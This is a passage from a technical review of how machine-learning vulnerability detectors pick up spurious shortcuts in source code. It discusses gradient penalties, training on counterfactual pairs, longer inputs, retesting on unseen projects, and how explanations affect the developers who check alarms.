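| Ordinary | 32.0 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| Similarity to edited versions only | 26.9 | 29.0 | 21.9 |
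| Coca (edited versions and labels) | 35.9 | 38.1 | 32.3 |

Matching functions with their edited versions made every detector worse until the researchers added the labels, so the labels may be responsible for most of the gain. The paper doesn't include a run with the label term but without the edits, which would show how much the edits contribute.

There is some evidence that Coca changed what the detectors used. For ReVeal, the overlap between the explanations and the annotated vulnerable statements rose from 34% to 45%, and from 29% to 36% when the explanations came from the token-deleting search by Suneja and colleagues. However, the detection test split the functions at random, so a detector could still benefit from recognising projects. The test also used unedited code, so it did not measure how the detectors would cope with edits.

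A model trained to avoid one shortcut can also start relying on another. Li and colleagues show this with a model that predicts the types of variables. It wrongly classified `isFatal` as an error object instead of a true-or-false value because it relied on words such as `Error`. After training on adversarially edited code, it gave some weight to the value `false`, which indicates the right type, but also to the unrelated name `stackTrace`, and still got the type wrong. Li and colleagues' method adds to this training by putting functions with similar logic in the same batch and teaching the model to represent those with the same label similarly. The model trained this way classified `isFatal` correctly.

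### Penalising reliance on irrelevant code

If an analyst can mark the irrelevant parts of the input, training can penalise the model for responding to them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the loss

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,G_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad G_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

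The first term is the usual training loss, which is small when the correct labels get high probabilities. In the other terms, *p* is the predicted probability, *G* is the gradient of its logarithm, *n* indexes examples, *k* indexes classes and θ is the model's weights. *A* is 1 where input component *d* of example *n* is irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The middle term is large if a small change to an irrelevant component would change the prediction.

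The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% in testing. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached without any squares.

For a vulnerability detector, marking only comments, spacing and arbitrary names is safer than marking every line except the labelled vulnerable ones. In `greet`, marking all the other lines would penalise the model for using the declaration of `buf`, which it needs to know the buffer's size. It would also teach the model to rely on harmless lines wherever the labels are wrong. Published tests of the penalty cover images, text and tables of measurements, and nobody seems to have applied it to labelled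 vulnerable lines.

A model can satisfy this loss and still use the shortcut. Suppose *s* is 1 for functions with trailing spaces and 0 for the others, and the model's output before conversion to a probability depends on it as follows:

$$g(s) = \begin{cases} -2 & s < 0.4 \\ 20(s - 0.5) & 0.4 \le s \le 0.6 \\ 2 & s > 0.6 \end{cases}$$

The curve is flat at 0 and 1, the only values in the training data, so the gradient and the penalty are zero at both, even though adding trailing spaces raises the probability of "vulnerable" from 0.12 to 0.88. Code is especially prone to this problem because a token is either present or absent.

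Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient anywhere near the training example:

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

The mask *m* marks irrelevant input, as *A* did, and ξ is a change to that input smaller than ε. In the example above, the model is penalized when ε = 0.5, which reaches the steep part of the curve, but not when ε = 0.3. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so the researchers approximate it by sampling randomly, searching with gradients or calculating an upper bound. On images and text, their method made 20% fewer errors than earlier ones, and it could work with only a fifth of the training examples marked.

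Even this version can't penalise a feature that nobody marked. If comments make functions longer and the analyst marks only the comments, the model can still use the length. The analyst can't mark missing indentation, because it has no token. For source code, it may be simpler to edit the feature and train the model to give the same prediction for both versions, since this tests the actual change rather than a gradient.

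### Training on counterfactual pairs

A detector trained without patched twins has little reason to learn what a fix looks like. Egea and colleagues created such pairs with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They started with 14,944 PrimeVul functions, selected for the flaw type "improper input validation", of which only 471 were vulnerable. For each function, they gave GPT-4o-mini the code, its label and the flaw type, and asked for a minimal edit that would reverse the label. In one clean function, it changed the first line below to the second:

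```c
return net_cmd(pn, NET_GET_RATE, NULL, 0);
return net_cmd(pn, NET_GET_RATE, &user_input, sizeof(user_input));
```

It also added `user_input` as a parameter. After removing faulty results, the researchers had 13,778 pairs. They trained a Devign-style graph network on different mixtures of original and generated functions, repeating examples from the rarer groups to keep the classes balanced. They kept both members of each pair in the same part of the data, so the network was never tested on the counterpart of a function it had trained on.

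The paper's headline results are a rise in accuracy from 51.8% to 97.8%, in pairwise accuracy from 4.5% to 95.8%, and in worst-group accuracy from 0.7% to 85.5%. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which both predictions are correct. For worst-group accuracy, the researchers group functions by the similarity of their internal representations, split each group by label, and report the lowest accuracy. The improved figures come from two different models:

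| Training mixture (original/generated) | Accuracy | Both predictions correct | Both flagged | Both wrong | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 60/40 | 97.8% | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 87.0% |
| 50/50 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 85.5% |
| Rule: "generated means vulnerable" | 96.9% | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.1% | – |

The last row doesn't come from the paper. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test counterfactuals. Most of the original functions were clean, so it wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions and only 429 of the clean ones. If the test set has the same proportions, a detector that could recognise GPT-4o-mini's style would match these results without using any information about vulnerabilities.

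Some of the generated code is easy to recognise. Both vulnerable examples printed in the paper have a comment describing the flaw, such as "Introduced vulnerability: accepting user input without validation", and the paper doesn't mention removing such comments. Converting the code to a graph may discard the comments, but a parameter called `user_input` would remain.

Repeating the rarer groups makes this shortcut less useful during training, because vulnerable originals then appear more often. But only about 340 different vulnerable originals were available for training, so a network could memorise them and use GPT-4o-mini's style for the rest. The simple rule would get both predictions wrong in about 3% of pairs. The 60/40 model never did, so it can't be following that rule. It could still be flagging everything GPT-4o-mini wrote, plus any original in which it detected a flaw.

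The model trained only on originals started low, catching 3.6% of the vulnerable test functions, but only about 3.1% of all such functions in the test set were originals. It may therefore have caught most of the real flaws and missed the generated ones, which were unlike anything in its training data.

The paper's two results tables also sometimes disagree. One implies that a model trained only on generated functions flagged 36% of the clean test functions, and the other implies that it flagged 58%.

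Egea and colleagues also compared explanations by measuring the distance between the average attributions for vulnerable and clean functions. A larger distance is supposed to mean that the model separates the classes more clearly. The distance was 0.0016 for the 50/50 model and 0.0006 for the model trained on originals, but only 0.0001 for the 60/40 model, which was the most accurate. This measure is therefore poor evidence that the training improved the basis for the model's predictions.

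Three checks would help to settle the matter:

- Have GPT-4o-mini rewrite clean functions without adding a flaw. If the detector flags them, it is reacting to the style.
- Test the detector on real functions and their developers' patches.
- Report the results separately for the 40 or so test pairs in which the original was the vulnerable one.

Training on pairs alone may also be unwise, because most code in a project is nothing like a patched vulnerability and a detector has to recognise that code as clean too. Debeyan and Hall varied the number of "easy negatives" (clean functions very different from the vulnerable ones) in the training data and tested the models on entire projects. Adding easy negatives improved the results, up to about 15 per vulnerable function.

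### Inputs that lack the flaw or its context

When a flaw is beyond the input limit, the obvious repair is a longer input. But a higher overall F1, such as LineVul's after the switch to LongCoder, doesn't show which functions benefited. If the diagnosis was right, most of the newly detected flaws should be beyond the old limit. If just as many were within it, something else about the new model must have helped.

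Errors caused by missing callers need a different test. The TensorFlow Lite function that divides by `num_splits` is safe if its caller rules out zero. An analyst can run the detector on the function twice, once with a caller that rules out zero and once with an equally long caller that doesn't. A detector that uses the context should flag only the second version. Training a language model to reason better, as DAGVul does, doesn't replace this context, because the model still can't use a check in a file it never receives.

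Sometimes the detector's preprocessing discards information before it reaches the model, as with the buffer sizes in VulDeePecker. Changing the loss cannot restore that information. Running a few vulnerable functions and their patched versions through the preprocessing and comparing the outputs takes minutes and should come before any retraining.

Another option is to add a written analysis to the input. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) presents VulnLens, in which a language model describes a function from seven perspectives, without access to its label and without classifying it as vulnerable or not. A trained detector then takes both the code and the description as input. On 526 PrimeVul functions held out from training, VulnLens reached 75.5% accuracy, 7.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 alone.

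Two reviewers judged 98.6% of GPT-5.4's descriptions fully correct on average. But a correct description can still omit the flaw, and the detector may respond to a description's tone or length instead of its content. Swapping the descriptions of a vulnerable function and its patched version would show how much the detector relies on the descriptions.

### Retesting the repaired detector

A higher score on the old test set doesn't prove that a repair worked. That test set usually contains the same shortcuts as the training data, so a model can score higher by using them more effectively. A successful repair may even lower the score. When Imgrund and colleagues trained LineVul on uniformly styled code, it did worse on the original test functions but better on functions from Chromium and Debian.

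The same problem affects the choice of penalty strength, λ₁. Ross and colleagues warn against choosing it by validation accuracy if the validation data share the misleading feature, since this would favour models that use that feature. They recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal.

A retest should therefore include code from projects that are not in the training data. Li and colleagues trained on 700 GitHub projects and kept 200 others for testing. Half of the functions are vulnerable. The repaired model below combines adversarial training with their method.

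| Test functions | Original CodeBERT | Repaired CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| From the training projects | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| From unseen projects | 64.0% | 64.7% |
| From unseen projects, adversarially edited | 61.5% | 64.8% |

The repair made the detector more resistant to edits but hardly improved its accuracy on unseen projects, which remained 18 points lower than on familiar ones. Testing only on edited code would have made the repair look more successful than it was. Projects also copy libraries from each other, so it is worth searching the unseen projects for functions that occur in the training data.

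Testing the detector on pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions shows whether it responds to the fix. Developers' patches are preferable to generated ones, and neither version should have appeared in training. Random guessing gets both predictions right in 25% of pairs, and a detector that flags everything never gets both right. It is best to compare the old and new models on the same pairs and look at those where the result changed. Suppose the repaired model gets 30 pairs right that the old one got wrong, but gets 12 wrong that the old one got right. If the repair had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

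Running the detector on edited code tests whether the suspected shortcut is gone. Some edits should preserve the flaw and others should remove it, and harmless edits of the same size should serve as controls. At least some edits should be of a kind not used in training. For example, Coca's training already includes renamed variables, so testing the detector with inserted calls would be more informative.

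In all three tests, the analyst should set each model's threshold on separate data to give the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a model that merely flags more code may appear to have improved. Explaining the new model's predictions is also useful, mainly for spotting a new shortcut that has replaced the old one. Pintore and colleagues point out that Detection Alignment works with other detectors and attribution methods, so the analyst could calculate it before and after the repair. A higher value would be encouraging only if the attribution method, the functions and the labels stayed the same.

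### Explanations for the people who check the alarms

Some errors will remain after any change to the data or the model, so developers still have to decide which alarms to believe. In *How vulnerability explanations help software practitioners confirm and fix code vulnerabilities*, Al Debeyan, Hall and colleagues (2026) gave 99 software practitioners coding exercises with code labelled as vulnerable. They tested four forms of explanation: the vulnerable lines, the type of vulnerability, a short text and a long text. All four helped participants confirm that the code was vulnerable and fix it correctly.

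Short texts led to the best results, although participants said they preferred long ones. Debeyan and Hall's earlier thesis, which also surveyed 99 practitioners, likewise reports that short texts worked best, but it says practitioners preferred them. The evidence on preference is therefore unclear.

Participants were also willing to accept a slightly less accurate detector for richer explanations. That is reasonable if the explanations are correct, but the reported benefits don't show whether practitioners would notice a wrong one. An explanation that confidently describes an overflow in safe code could make a false alarm more convincing. In vulnerable code, a wrong explanation could lead a developer to repair the wrong line and believe the vulnerability is fixed.

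Direct evidence on how wrong explanations affect developers seems to be lacking. The closest evidence comes from image classification. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, some participants recommended a model that relied on the background, even after seeing explanations of its predictions. For code, researchers could give some participants an explanation that points to a harmless line and others no explanation, then compare how many in each group accept false alarms and how many repair the real flaws.
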